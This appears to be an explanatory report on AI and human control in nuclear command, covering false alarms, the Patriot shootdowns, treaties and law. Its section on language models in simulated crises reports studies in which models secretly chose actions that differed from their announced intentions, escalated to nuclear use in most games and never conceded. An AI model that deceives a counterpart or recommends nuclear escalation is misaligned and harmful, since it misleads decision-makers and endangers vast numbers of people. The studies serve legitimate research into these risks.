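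Sometimes a human has almost no time to judge a threat. In May 2025, India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues see this time pressure as a strong incentive for Pakistan to speed up its response with AI. If software made the assessment, a person reviewing it in the remaining seconds could do little more than confirm it.

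In the first section's invented example, 3.8% of false alarms led to a mistaken launch with a human in the loop, compared with 27.8% with a human on the loop. The in-the-loop rate would rise to the on-the-loop rate only if the person's chance of recognising a false alarm fell from 95% to about 63%. The in-the-loop rate would be 76% if the person believed every alarm.

Even that rate is lower than it would be with an equally credulous human on the loop, when every false alarm would end in a launch. Critics are right that a person can be in the loop and exercise almost no judgement, but it still matters whether the system launches when that person does nothing.

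It is hard to tell how close any state is to this situation. Kimball quotes Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and help it interpret vast data streams. His statement goes further than his predecessor's request for AI specialists a year earlier, but it doesn't establish that AI assesses missile warnings, since the command also does a great deal of ordinary intelligence and planning work.

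### Where the critics disagree

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon should stop using the loop vocabulary. He writes about military targeting in general, but his objections apply to nuclear command too. One is that whether a person is in or on the loop depends on which process the loop is drawn around. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, and on the loop if the process is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead.

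He quotes Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of NORAD, which has a part in nuclear warning. In February 2020 O'Shaughnessy told senators that some systems had to move from a human in the loop to a "human on the loop" so that decisions could keep up with events, but that people would still make the decisions they were ethically required to make. If the military treated the assessment of an attack and the launch as separate loops, it could automate most of the assessment and still claim to have a human in the launch loop.

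DiNapoli also objects that the phrase sets no minimum for what the person must contribute, and that it draws attention away from the people who design and configure a system long before anyone uses it. The phrase encourages officials to add a person at the end and consider the problem solved.

Kimball calls the principle necessary but insufficient and wants to add prohibitions to it. Su and colleagues think it is more urgent for governments to specify which actions a person must control, because none has fully done so. They also report a more basic objection from officials of non-nuclear states, who worry that promising human control may make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Partly for this reason, the United States dropped the sentence on nuclear weapons from a 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought other countries' support.

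Saltini and Pan are the furthest from the official position because they would judge a command system by its risk of accidental launch, regardless of where people are involved in it. Suppose a new warning system cut false alarms by 90%, but no officer could understand how it produced its warnings. It might well pass Saltini and Pan's test. Someone who thinks people must understand what they approve would have reason to reject it, even if it made war less likely.

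### What meaningful human control would require

DiNapoli would replace the idea of a human in the loop with "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons. Under this standard, a person's involvement counts only if it can affect the outcome for good reasons. Su and colleagues summarise a 2024 UN report on what states think such control requires. Operators need enough information about the weapon and the circumstances to comply with international law. They must also be able to exercise judgement, limit the system's tasks and targets, change its mission, and interrupt it or switch it off.

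In nuclear command, the person in the loop would need to know which sensors support the warning, whether those sensors are independent of one another, and how often the software has been wrong. A president can't be expected to study error rates during an attack, so an adviser who understands them would have to be on the call and free to disagree with the software.

The UN list, as Su and colleagues summarise it, includes no minimum decision time, and a fixed number of minutes would be hard to justify. A better test might be whether the person could get a second, independent piece of evidence before deciding. An American president who waited for radar to confirm a satellite warning might meet this test, but a leader with 45 seconds to decide would not.

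The person also needs real alternatives. Refusing to launch feels like an option to a leader with submarines safely at sea, but hardly to a leader under pressure to "use or lose" the country's missiles. Meaningful control therefore depends partly on a state's weapons and war plans, and rules about software alone can't ensure it.

Russia is right that the phrase has no settled legal meaning, and a government could exploit the vagueness by calling almost any arrangement meaningful. But Russia also considers any discussion of "forms and degrees of human involvement" inappropriate, according to Su and colleagues. Many legal terms, such as "reasonable", became more definite as courts and governments applied them. States can't make "meaningful" more definite if they refuse to discuss how much involvement is enough.

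The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control" too. Its directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is no more precise. DiNapoli argues that the Pentagon in effect already applies a standard of meaningful human control to targeting, but that the standard is scattered across different rules.

### Language models in simulated crises

Two studies from 2026 tested what language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, recommend in nuclear crises. They are relevant to the critics' case because a president might receive options that such a model helped write.

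In *AI Arms and Influence*, the King's College London study that Robert Peters cited, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation imitated an accident by replacing a side's choice with a more violent one, and told only that side.

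Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for limited use on or near a battlefield, were fired in 95% of the games. In 76%, a model threatened a strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because the simulated accident had pushed a lesser choice to the top of the scale. No model picked any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. A model that looks restrained in tests without a deadline may still behave differently under time pressure, when a president would be most likely to rely on it.

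*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of games. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them crises that could escalate. The researchers varied which country was making the decision and added sentences that raised the pressure. They put each version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or it could recommend threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

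Depending on the model, between 8% and 23% of the crisis answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Less than 2% of each model's answers recommended actual use. All five of a model's answers to the same question agreed in only 43% of cases, and in 24% some recommended a nuclear option and others a non-nuclear one.

Payne's 95% is a share of games, while the 2% from Jensen and colleagues is a share of answers, so the two figures conflict less than they seem to. An average game in Payne's study contained about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of games of that length would include at least one strike. The remaining gap presumably comes from the study design, since Payne's models could lose the game and faced an opponent who could hit back.

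For a president's staff, the inconsistency may be more worrying than the average. Staff who asked a model once would not know that it might give the opposite advice a minute later. The wording of the question also affected the advice. When the researchers added that the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, DeepSeek recommended nuclear options 8.3 percentage points more often, and GPT and GLM about 4 points more often. The other five models showed no significant change. In a real crisis, staff could easily write such sentences without meaning to influence the answer.

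Neither study shows how a state would act. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial" and writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. He gave the leaders personalities and, in some prompts, told a model that its opportunity might not come again, which invites risk-taking. Jensen and colleagues left out choices that real leaders would have, such as consulting allies or asking for more information. They had no human answers for comparison, so the models' answers might be more or less warlike than experts' answers to the same questions. A government would probably configure and test its own system, and officials could ignore its advice. Both studies tested model versions that developers have since replaced.

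### Comparing the remedies

Kimball proposes barring AI from specific functions. Software could help with early warning but would have to be physically disconnected from the authority to launch. AI would not be allowed to choose targets for nuclear war plans or suggest new ones during a nuclear war. Automated "firebreaks" would block any step towards nuclear use that a person had not approved.

Physical separation would stop a faulty program from launching missiles by itself, but a person could still act on the program's mistaken conclusion. A list of barred functions covers only the uses its drafters thought of. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that AI also supports intelligence analysis and cyber operations, which can influence what leaders believe about an enemy long before anyone consults a war plan.

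The initiative therefore recommends fail-safe reviews, regular and independent examinations of how nuclear weapons might be used by accident, by mistake or without authorization. The United States carried one out in 2022, according to Su and colleagues. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behaved as their designers intended and that engineers could test them adequately. The initiative warns that both assumptions may fail for AI, so reviewers would have to find out where AI is used and what depends on it.

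A government can order such a review without waiting for a rival to agree, and it can keep the findings secret. This makes reviews the easiest remedy to adopt, but other countries would have little reason to feel safer. A review also achieves nothing if the government ignores the findings.

Saltini and Pan want states to agree on a maximum risk of accidental nuclear launch, and they suggest one in ten million a year. They borrow the idea from the regulation of nuclear power. In 1986 the American regulator set a goal that a reactor accident should cause a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years of operation. To estimate the risk of a launch, engineers would trace each way an accident could start and multiply the probabilities that successive safeguards would fail.

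Adding a person helps much less when that person is likely to make the same mistake as the machine, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose software reports a non-existent attack once a year. Other systems miss the error one time in 100, officers miss it one time in 100, and leaders then launch one time in ten. The risk of a mistaken launch is one in 100,000 a year, which is 100 times the proposed limit. If the officers instead rely on the same faulty data as the other systems, and so miss half of the errors that reach them, the risk rises to one in 2,000 a year.

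A government using the method has to state its assumptions, but nobody could check the final number against experience. About 80 years without an accidental nuclear launch rule out, at 95% confidence, only a constant annual risk above roughly 3.7%, which is hundreds of thousands of times the proposed limit. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method handles human and organisational failures poorly, and that a reliable estimate may be impossible. In that case, they argue, the attempt would at least have shown how little the pledges guarantee.

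Moving away from plans for prompt retaliation, as Kimball also proposes, would address the critics' complaint most directly by giving leaders more time. This would help against any false alarm, whether it came from AI, an old computer or a training tape. But Su and colleagues find that states seem to be holding more firmly to launch-on-warning postures, and India and Pakistan are so close together that a change of plan can't remove the limit distance puts on their warning time. For a country that already has submarines at sea, more time still seems the most valuable of these remedies, because it makes every other check more useful.

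### A treaty against automated launch

Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They believe no such system is in operation yet, which should make a ban easier to accept. The ban might have to cover drones and other vehicles that can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, since a state could otherwise avoid it by calling them conventional.

A treaty would need careful wording. One about autonomous vehicles might not cover a command system that ordered crewed or silo-based missiles to launch, and one about AI, like section 1638, would not cover a command system that used no AI. A ban on any nuclear launch without a person's positive order at the time would cover both. But it would not stop a president from approving whatever the software recommended, so it would address the proposal for an American dead hand better than it would address Saltini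 and Pan's concern.

Verification would be very difficult, for the same reasons that a state would struggle to prove an automated threat was real. Under older arms control treaties, inspectors could count missiles and silos with help from satellites. Nobody can see a launch system's settings from outside, and states would be unlikely to let inspectors examine the code. Even an honest inspection would show only how the system was set that day, and operators could change the setting afterward.

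Saltini and Pan cite this difficulty against bans and other fixed rules. Their own proposal has much the same weakness, because a rival would have to trust a risk calculation based on secret data. Kimball's suggestion of regular reports to an international group of experts would reveal something about each state's policy, though a dishonest government could leave things out. The Arms Control Association has also called for independent audits. Su and colleagues propose rules of conduct modelled on the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea, and other states can see how a ship or drone behaves without reading its code.

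An unverified ban might still be worth having, because a state that wants to frighten others with an automated threat has to tell them about it, and so admit a breach. The ban would do less to stop a state from automating in secret to reassure its own leaders, as Moscow did with Perimeter.

### The General Assembly resolution

The UN General Assembly first tried to address AI in nuclear command in late 2025. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico led the effort, according to fundsforNGOs' *Understanding the UN’s Groundbreaking Resolution on AI in Nuclear Command Systems* (2025). The Assembly's disarmament committee approved their draft on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

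The Assembly demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Such resolutions carry political weight but do not bind states.

No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United Nations lists nine opponents: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), an analysis from a Singapore research school.

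The American objection went beyond nuclear weapons. The US delegation spoke against a companion resolution on military AI, warning of "a global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under central control. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote on nuclear command to the same outlook. Russia had already argued that talks on governing AI were premature while states lacked a common understanding of the technology.

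Britain and France are more puzzling, since both had promised human control in 2022. They may have disliked the demand for human control over whole command systems, when their own pledge covered only "critical" actions. The reference to eliminating nuclear weapons may also have put them off. At the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by Kimball's account, the five recognised nuclear powers removed every passage that would have committed them to start disarmament negotiations. The reference to elimination let the non-nuclear states demand human control without seeming to approve of nuclear weapons.

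The resolution placed the subject on the provisional agenda for the Assembly's session in autumn 2026 (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Kimball judged that informal exchanges under another 2025 resolution, on military AI more broadly, had been inconclusive by July. Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with a commitment to develop rules by 2028 (Arab News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). After opposition from the United States and Russia, the agreement left open whether those rules would be legally binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

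## Can a supervisor with a veto stop a mistaken launch?

A ban on automated launch would matter less if supervisors reliably stopped mistaken launches. To stop one, a supervisor has to recognise that the alarm is false, decide before the launch and get a stop order through. In the first section's invented example, each step usually succeeded, yet more than a quarter of false alarms still ended in a launch.

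No country has published a record of people supervising an automated nuclear launch system, so the evidence has to come from nuclear warning centres and conventional air defence. Officers in warning centres have judged false alarms, but no automated system was set to launch if they failed to intervene. Air defence crews have supervised systems that fire conventional missiles unless someone stops them.

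### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and several American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. A training scenario had got into the computers that ran the live warning system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which were tracking no missiles, and dismissed the warning after about six minutes. Fighter aircraft had already taken off.

The following June, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a growing number of missiles heading for the United States. Bomber crews started their engines. But NORAD's sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers at different command posts did not match, so officers concluded within minutes that there was no attack. The fault was in a 46-cent computer chip in a device that relayed warning data. To show that the line was working, the device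 constantly sent messages in the format of an attack warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. The failing chip turned some of the zeros into twos.

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to judge. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study from the Washington research institute CNAS, describes it briefly. A new warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report an attack to headquarters. He reported a malfunction instead, because he suspected the computer and thought it made no sense for the United States to start a nuclear war with five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the false alarm. Petrov decided within minutes, but he said years later that he had never been certain, and that he knew he was right only when nothing had happened after 23 minutes.

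Petrov's decision is the best-known argument for keeping people in nuclear command, and part of the argument is sound. He drew on knowledge of what a real American attack would probably look like, which was not in the satellite data. A fixed rule could have done the same only if its designer had anticipated the problem, and even then the designer might have set the threshold too low, at four missiles for example.

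Petrov is much weaker evidence about what a typical officer would do. He was an engineer who knew the system's weaknesses, and he believed his colleagues, career soldiers with no civilian training, might well have reported an attack. He also had an easier task than a supervisor with a veto, because he only had to avoid raising the alarm. CNAS points out that nobody knows how headquarters would have responded if he had raised it. Under an automated system, an officer with the same doubts would have had to cancel his country's retaliation partly on a guess, and waiting 23 minutes to be sure would probably have taken too long.

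Three correct judgements are also too few to show that officers judge such alarms reliably. Officers who misjudged half of them would still get three in a row right one time in eight. The record is also biased towards correct judgements, because a mistake that led to nuclear war would have left few people to record it. American officers dismissed many lesser false readings in the same years, which is reassuring about routine work but is weaker evidence about the rare alarm that looks like a full attack.

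### How people treat advice from a machine

Experiments can test more people, but not under the same pressure. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds.

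In most of the real rounds, participants gave an answer and then received advice, which they could follow or ignore. The advice came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and the experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They also randomized whether the advice was right or wrong.

People changed their answer 23% of the time. The advice was wrong in about half the rounds, so it would have contradicted the participant's first answer in about half of them too. If people switched only when the advice contradicted them, they did so in nearly half of those cases, even though the advice was no more accurate than chance. They had no way of knowing that, and most were not good at the task themselves. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right.

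People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to follow its advice. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know enough to feel at ease with AI but not enough to see its limits. Participants who had got every practice round wrong were also more likely to switch after AI advice, doing so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had got every round right.

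When the adviser was supposedly well trained, participants deferred more often to the human analyst than to the AI, so some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to anyone who sounds qualified.

The experiment probably understates the problem for a supervisor with a veto. Participants chose an answer before they saw the advice, and that answer stood unless they changed it. A launch supervisor would see the machine's conclusion first, and it would stand unless the supervisor intervened. On the other hand, participants' mistakes had no deadly consequences, and Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people trusted algorithms less as the stakes rose. They also argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft. That is reasonable, but the public is a weaker stand-in for an officer trained for years to watch for a nuclear attack.

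### The Chinese ship

According to an American intelligence report in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) reported that the military began planning an operation against the ship. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, two of CNN's four sources said armed troops were going to board the ship, and the other two said aircraft were already in the air.

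The report was false. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, and it had misidentified the cargo. Officials discovered the error when they reviewed the intelligence shortly before the operation, according to *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. The Jerusalem Post credits a special operations analyst with the discovery, but this may be a garbled reference to the analyst who had used the chatbot.

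All of this comes from anonymous sources, and the American military had not commented when the story broke. If the account is accurate, people did catch the error, as supporters of human control would hope, but by then others had drawn up plans and perhaps launched aircraft based on the report. The report seems to have reached them as ordinary intelligence from a human analyst, so a warning not to trust AI too much would not have helped them. A launch supervisor could have the same problem if a chatbot's mistake had entered the intelligence that made an attack seem likely. A ship also moves slowly enough to leave time for a second look.

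### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot, an American air defence system, is the best-documented case of people supervising a weapon that can fire by itself. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise the shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) draws on his more than 35 years of work on the system as an engineering psychologist, much of it for the US Army. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

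The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. A battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The British inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence summarised in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that a good deal had gone wrong before that minute began:

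- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq might have had, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado.
- The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that its crew did not know about.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, and they had a poor picture of the airspace.
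- The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed the rules and fired in what they believed was self-defence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

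Sources disagree on which mode the battery that shot down the Tornado was in. Class slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) suggest that both shootdowns happened in automatic mode, whereas CNAS writes that the Tornado battery was in semi-automatic mode and that an operator approved the shot. The British account, in which the crew decided and launched, fits the CNAS version better. If the CNAS version is right, the crew were in the loop and approved the machine's mistake, so the Tornado shootdown was not a case of a failed veto.

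After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before any shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone brought them to ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. By Hawley's account, the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at whatever the computer has identified as a threat, and one did. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, and its seeker locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18.

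The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises a different version from Central Command, in which two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile. They grew more confident because their reports agreed, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Hawley's explains more, since Central Command's summary gave no reason why anyone had confused a jet with a much faster missile. He also led the army's later research into the accidents, but he had warned the army about automatic mode in 1992 and so had an interest in being proved right.

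If Hawley is right, the supervisor caused the mistaken launch rather than merely failing to stop it, because he did not know or had forgotten what the machine would do next. This matters for Lowther and McGiffin's proposal for an American dead hand, in which a president could switch between manual and automatic modes during a crisis, because a safe default protects people only if they know which default is in force.

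### Boredom and rare events

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and probably hit every one. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. With so many friendly flights, wrongly shooting down one in 20,000 was enough to produce two mistaken engagements alongside nine correct ones.

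Nuclear warning has a worse ratio, because every warning of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false. A supervisor would spend a whole career watching for something that had never happened. An American general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help after the shootdowns described a Patriot crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley thinks people are very bad at this kind of work. Attention drifts when nothing happens for long periods, and an operator who has only been monitoring a system needs time to understand the situation before he can usefully intervene. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, even if humans are officially in control, and he is no longer sure what adequate training would be. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, similarly concludes that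 the supervisor of a system in automatic mode may have only a "time-restricted veto", and does not always know enough about the situation, or about how the software picks its targets, to use it well.

The 1979 alarm gives a rough idea of how long a good decision takes. Experienced officers with working sensors and telephones needed about six minutes to reach the right answer. If an automated system had given them five minutes to veto a launch, they would have been about a minute too late.

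A designer could allow more time by making the system wait for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter does. A system that launches on warning has to act before the missiles land, so its veto window can't be longer than their remaining flight time.

### Why interceptors are different

Militaries accept supervised automatic fire in air defence because a salvo of missiles can arrive faster than a crew can respond. Armed Forces Journal's *Appropriate autonomy* gives this as the reason Patriot and Aegis, a naval air defence system, have fully autonomous modes. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) reports that Phalanx, a ship's defensive gun, can also select and engage targets by itself under defined conditions. Even Hawley favours a high level of automation against a mass missile attack. He worries that an operator who trusts the machine too little might hold it back.

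American policy allows this. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) complains that Pentagon officials and others keep citing a requirement for a human in the loop that does not exist. Scott Bessent's November 2026 remark about major military operations would not necessarily change the policy, since firing one interceptor is hardly a major operation.

The consequences of error also favour firing. According to estimates in the MIT slides, failing to shoot at an incoming missile could kill thousands of people, while wrongly shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If the first error killed 1,000 people and the second killed ten, a commander who wanted to minimise expected deaths would fire whenever the target had more than about a 1% chance of being a missile, so a machine that is often wrong can still be worth having.

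The calculation is very different for a retaliatory nuclear missile, because launching it does not stop the missiles already on their way. It might destroy some weapons that the enemy has not yet fired. Otherwise, its value lies in deterring an attack, and once a real attack is under way, deterrence has failed. If the alarm is false, the launch kills a very large number of people and probably starts the war that the system was meant to prevent. Deterrence may still be a good reason to promise retaliation, but carrying it out does not save a comparable number of lives to weigh against the harm of a mistaken launch.

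A Patriot operator can also abort an interceptor in flight, which nobody could do with an intercontinental missile. An army board wanted to reprimand the officer in the F/A-18 case for not aborting, but Hawley thought this unfair, and Central Command decided against any punishment. In air defence, a military can learn from its accidents. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, and the army later changed its training.

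Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down Soviet nuclear missiles. Once someone gave the go-ahead, Safeguard's computers did nearly everything. Hawley considers that reasonable for a system meant to fight at the edge of space, in a war where commanders would have tolerated almost any risk. Problems arose when the army used similar logic in crowded airspace. Whether such a design is sensible depends on the job, which is a reason not to read too much into the Patriot record, either for or against a supervisor's veto.

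### Getting the stop order through

A supervisor who quickly and correctly decides to veto a launch must still get the order to the launch system, and the attack that triggered the system may already have cut the link. Soviet planners dropped a version of Perimeter that used a timer because they feared that an order to stop the launch would fail.

If the supervisor loses the veto during a real nuclear attack, the intended retaliation goes ahead. The dangerous case is an event that looks like a nuclear attack and also breaks the supervisor's link. A conventional strike on a command centre or an ordinary fault might do both. In November 1961, Strategic Air Command lost contact with both NORAD and the early-warning radars, and bomber crews prepared to take off. The supposedly separate lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. The faulty chip of 1980 was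 also in communications equipment.

In the first section's example, a false alarm and a broken link were independent, and the signal got through 95% of the time. Suppose instead that whatever caused the false alarm also cut the link half the time. The supervisor would then stop only 38% of mistaken launches, down from 72.2%.

If a stop order were easy to send, an enemy could forge one and then attack without fear of retaliation, so designers would want to protect it with codes and checks. Those would take time and add ways for the order to fail. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked one set of identification codes, and the British inquiry found that this made the accident more likely.

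Putting the supervisor next to the launch equipment would shorten the link but leave them with less information. The Defense Science Board wrote that a Patriot battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone". After an attack, the crew in Perimeter's bunker would be similarly isolated, with little way to find out whether they should launch.

Even when the link works, a supervisor may not use it. In December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy jets over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jets for enemy missiles. One missile hit a jet, but both of the jet's crew members ejected safely, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. The other passed within a plane's length or two of its target. The firing was over in about a minute, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified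 Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

A voice had called over a working radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread through the carrier group that the ship might be firing on its own side, but the officer on watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reported in *Five minutes of chaos*.

### People make mistakes without machines

Supporters of automation could cite several of these cases against human control. The Gettysburg investigation blamed people under stress. In 1988, the crew of another American cruiser, the Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Global Times notes that Chinese internet users responded to the story about the ship by recalling American intelligence failures from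 before chatbots, such as the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

It is often hard to divide the blame between people and software. More than 150 people died when an American missile hit an Iranian elementary school in 2026, and critics quickly suspected AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human error instead. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a campaign in which software helped choose the targets and the military missed a note identifying one of them as a school. Both accounts could be true, since a person may have missed the note while checking the thousands of targets that software proposed.

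The objection that people decide badly under pressure, which Lowther also raised, is fair. But it is a poor argument for a human on the loop, who must be able to overrule a machine within minutes, when human judgment is at its worst. Someone who thinks people are hopeless under pressure should either want the system not to launch if the supervisor doesn't respond, or be prepared to trust the software without a supervisor. Trusting the software alone would require strong evidence that it almost never raises a false alarm.

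Researchers could, in principle, get better evidence about supervisors by putting trained officers through simulated warnings, some true and some false. They would randomly assign each officer either to approve launches or to veto them. The experiment would have to record how many decisions were correct and how long each correct one took, and cut communications in some runs. False alarms would have to be rare enough for the officers to get bored. Governments could also release their records of past false alarms, including those that officers took too long to dismiss.

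To show with 95% confidence that supervisors let through fewer than 1% of false alarms, researchers would need about 300 independent trials without a single failure. Officers who know they are in an experiment may also be more alert than on an ordinary night shift. An unannounced drill would be more realistic, but it could be mistaken for a real attack, as happened in 1979 when a training scenario appeared on live screens.

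## What the law requires of any nuclear use

International law limits how a state may respond, even to a nuclear attack, so a supervisor could correctly judge that an attack is real and still allow an unlawful launch. Governments developed those limits on the assumption that people would apply them.

### Two bodies of law

Under the law on the resort to force, the UN Charter prohibits a state from threatening or using force against another unless the Security Council authorises it or the state is defending itself "if an armed attack occurs". The attack need not be nuclear. Many lawyers accept that an attack has begun once missiles are in flight, so launch on warning isn't unlawful merely because no warhead has detonated yet.

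Self-defence must also meet two conditions of customary law, the unwritten law that forms when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Force must be necessary, meaning nothing milder would stop the attack. The state's whole response must also be proportionate, going no further than needed to halt or repel the attack.

The law of armed conflict governs how states fight, whoever started the war. Attackers may aim only at military targets, a rule called distinction. They must call off an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must take precautions to spare civilians. They may not use weapons that cause enemy soldiers unnecessary suffering.

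Both bodies of law contain a rule called proportionality, and a state can satisfy one rule while breaking the other. If an enemy fires a nuclear weapon at a warship and the victim responds by destroying every air base the enemy has, each strike might kill few civilians, but the campaign could go far beyond what was needed to stop the enemy. A single strike on a command bunker beneath a capital might be a restrained answer to a massive attack and still kill far too many civilians for that one target.

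Retaliation is difficult to justify under either body of law because it cannot stop missiles already in flight. Destroying missiles the enemy has yet to fire may well be necessary, but if none remain, it is hard to identify what the strike would halt, and punishment is not a military advantage. Some states claim a separate right to retaliate in kind, called belligerent reprisal, subject to its own conditions.

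### The 1996 advisory opinion

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The question came from a campaign by lawyers', physicians' and peace groups, according to Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026). The court's advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), does not bind states, but no other judicial statement on the subject has comparable authority.

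The 14 judges of the International Court of Justice agreed in 1996 that no rule specifically authorises the use of nuclear weapons. They found by 11 votes to 3 that no treaty or custom comprehensively prohibits it. Legality therefore depends on the general rules, and the judges held unanimously that any nuclear use must comply with both the law on the use of force and the law of armed conflict. None of the nuclear states that argued the case claimed an exemption, and Russia, Britain and the United States told the Court that the law of armed conflict covers nuclear weapons.

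The judges split seven to seven on what follows from those rules, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote carried the disputed paragraph. In it, the Court found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons "would generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict. But it could not "conclude definitively" whether either would be lawful if a state had to defend itself in extreme circumstances, with its "very survival" at stake.

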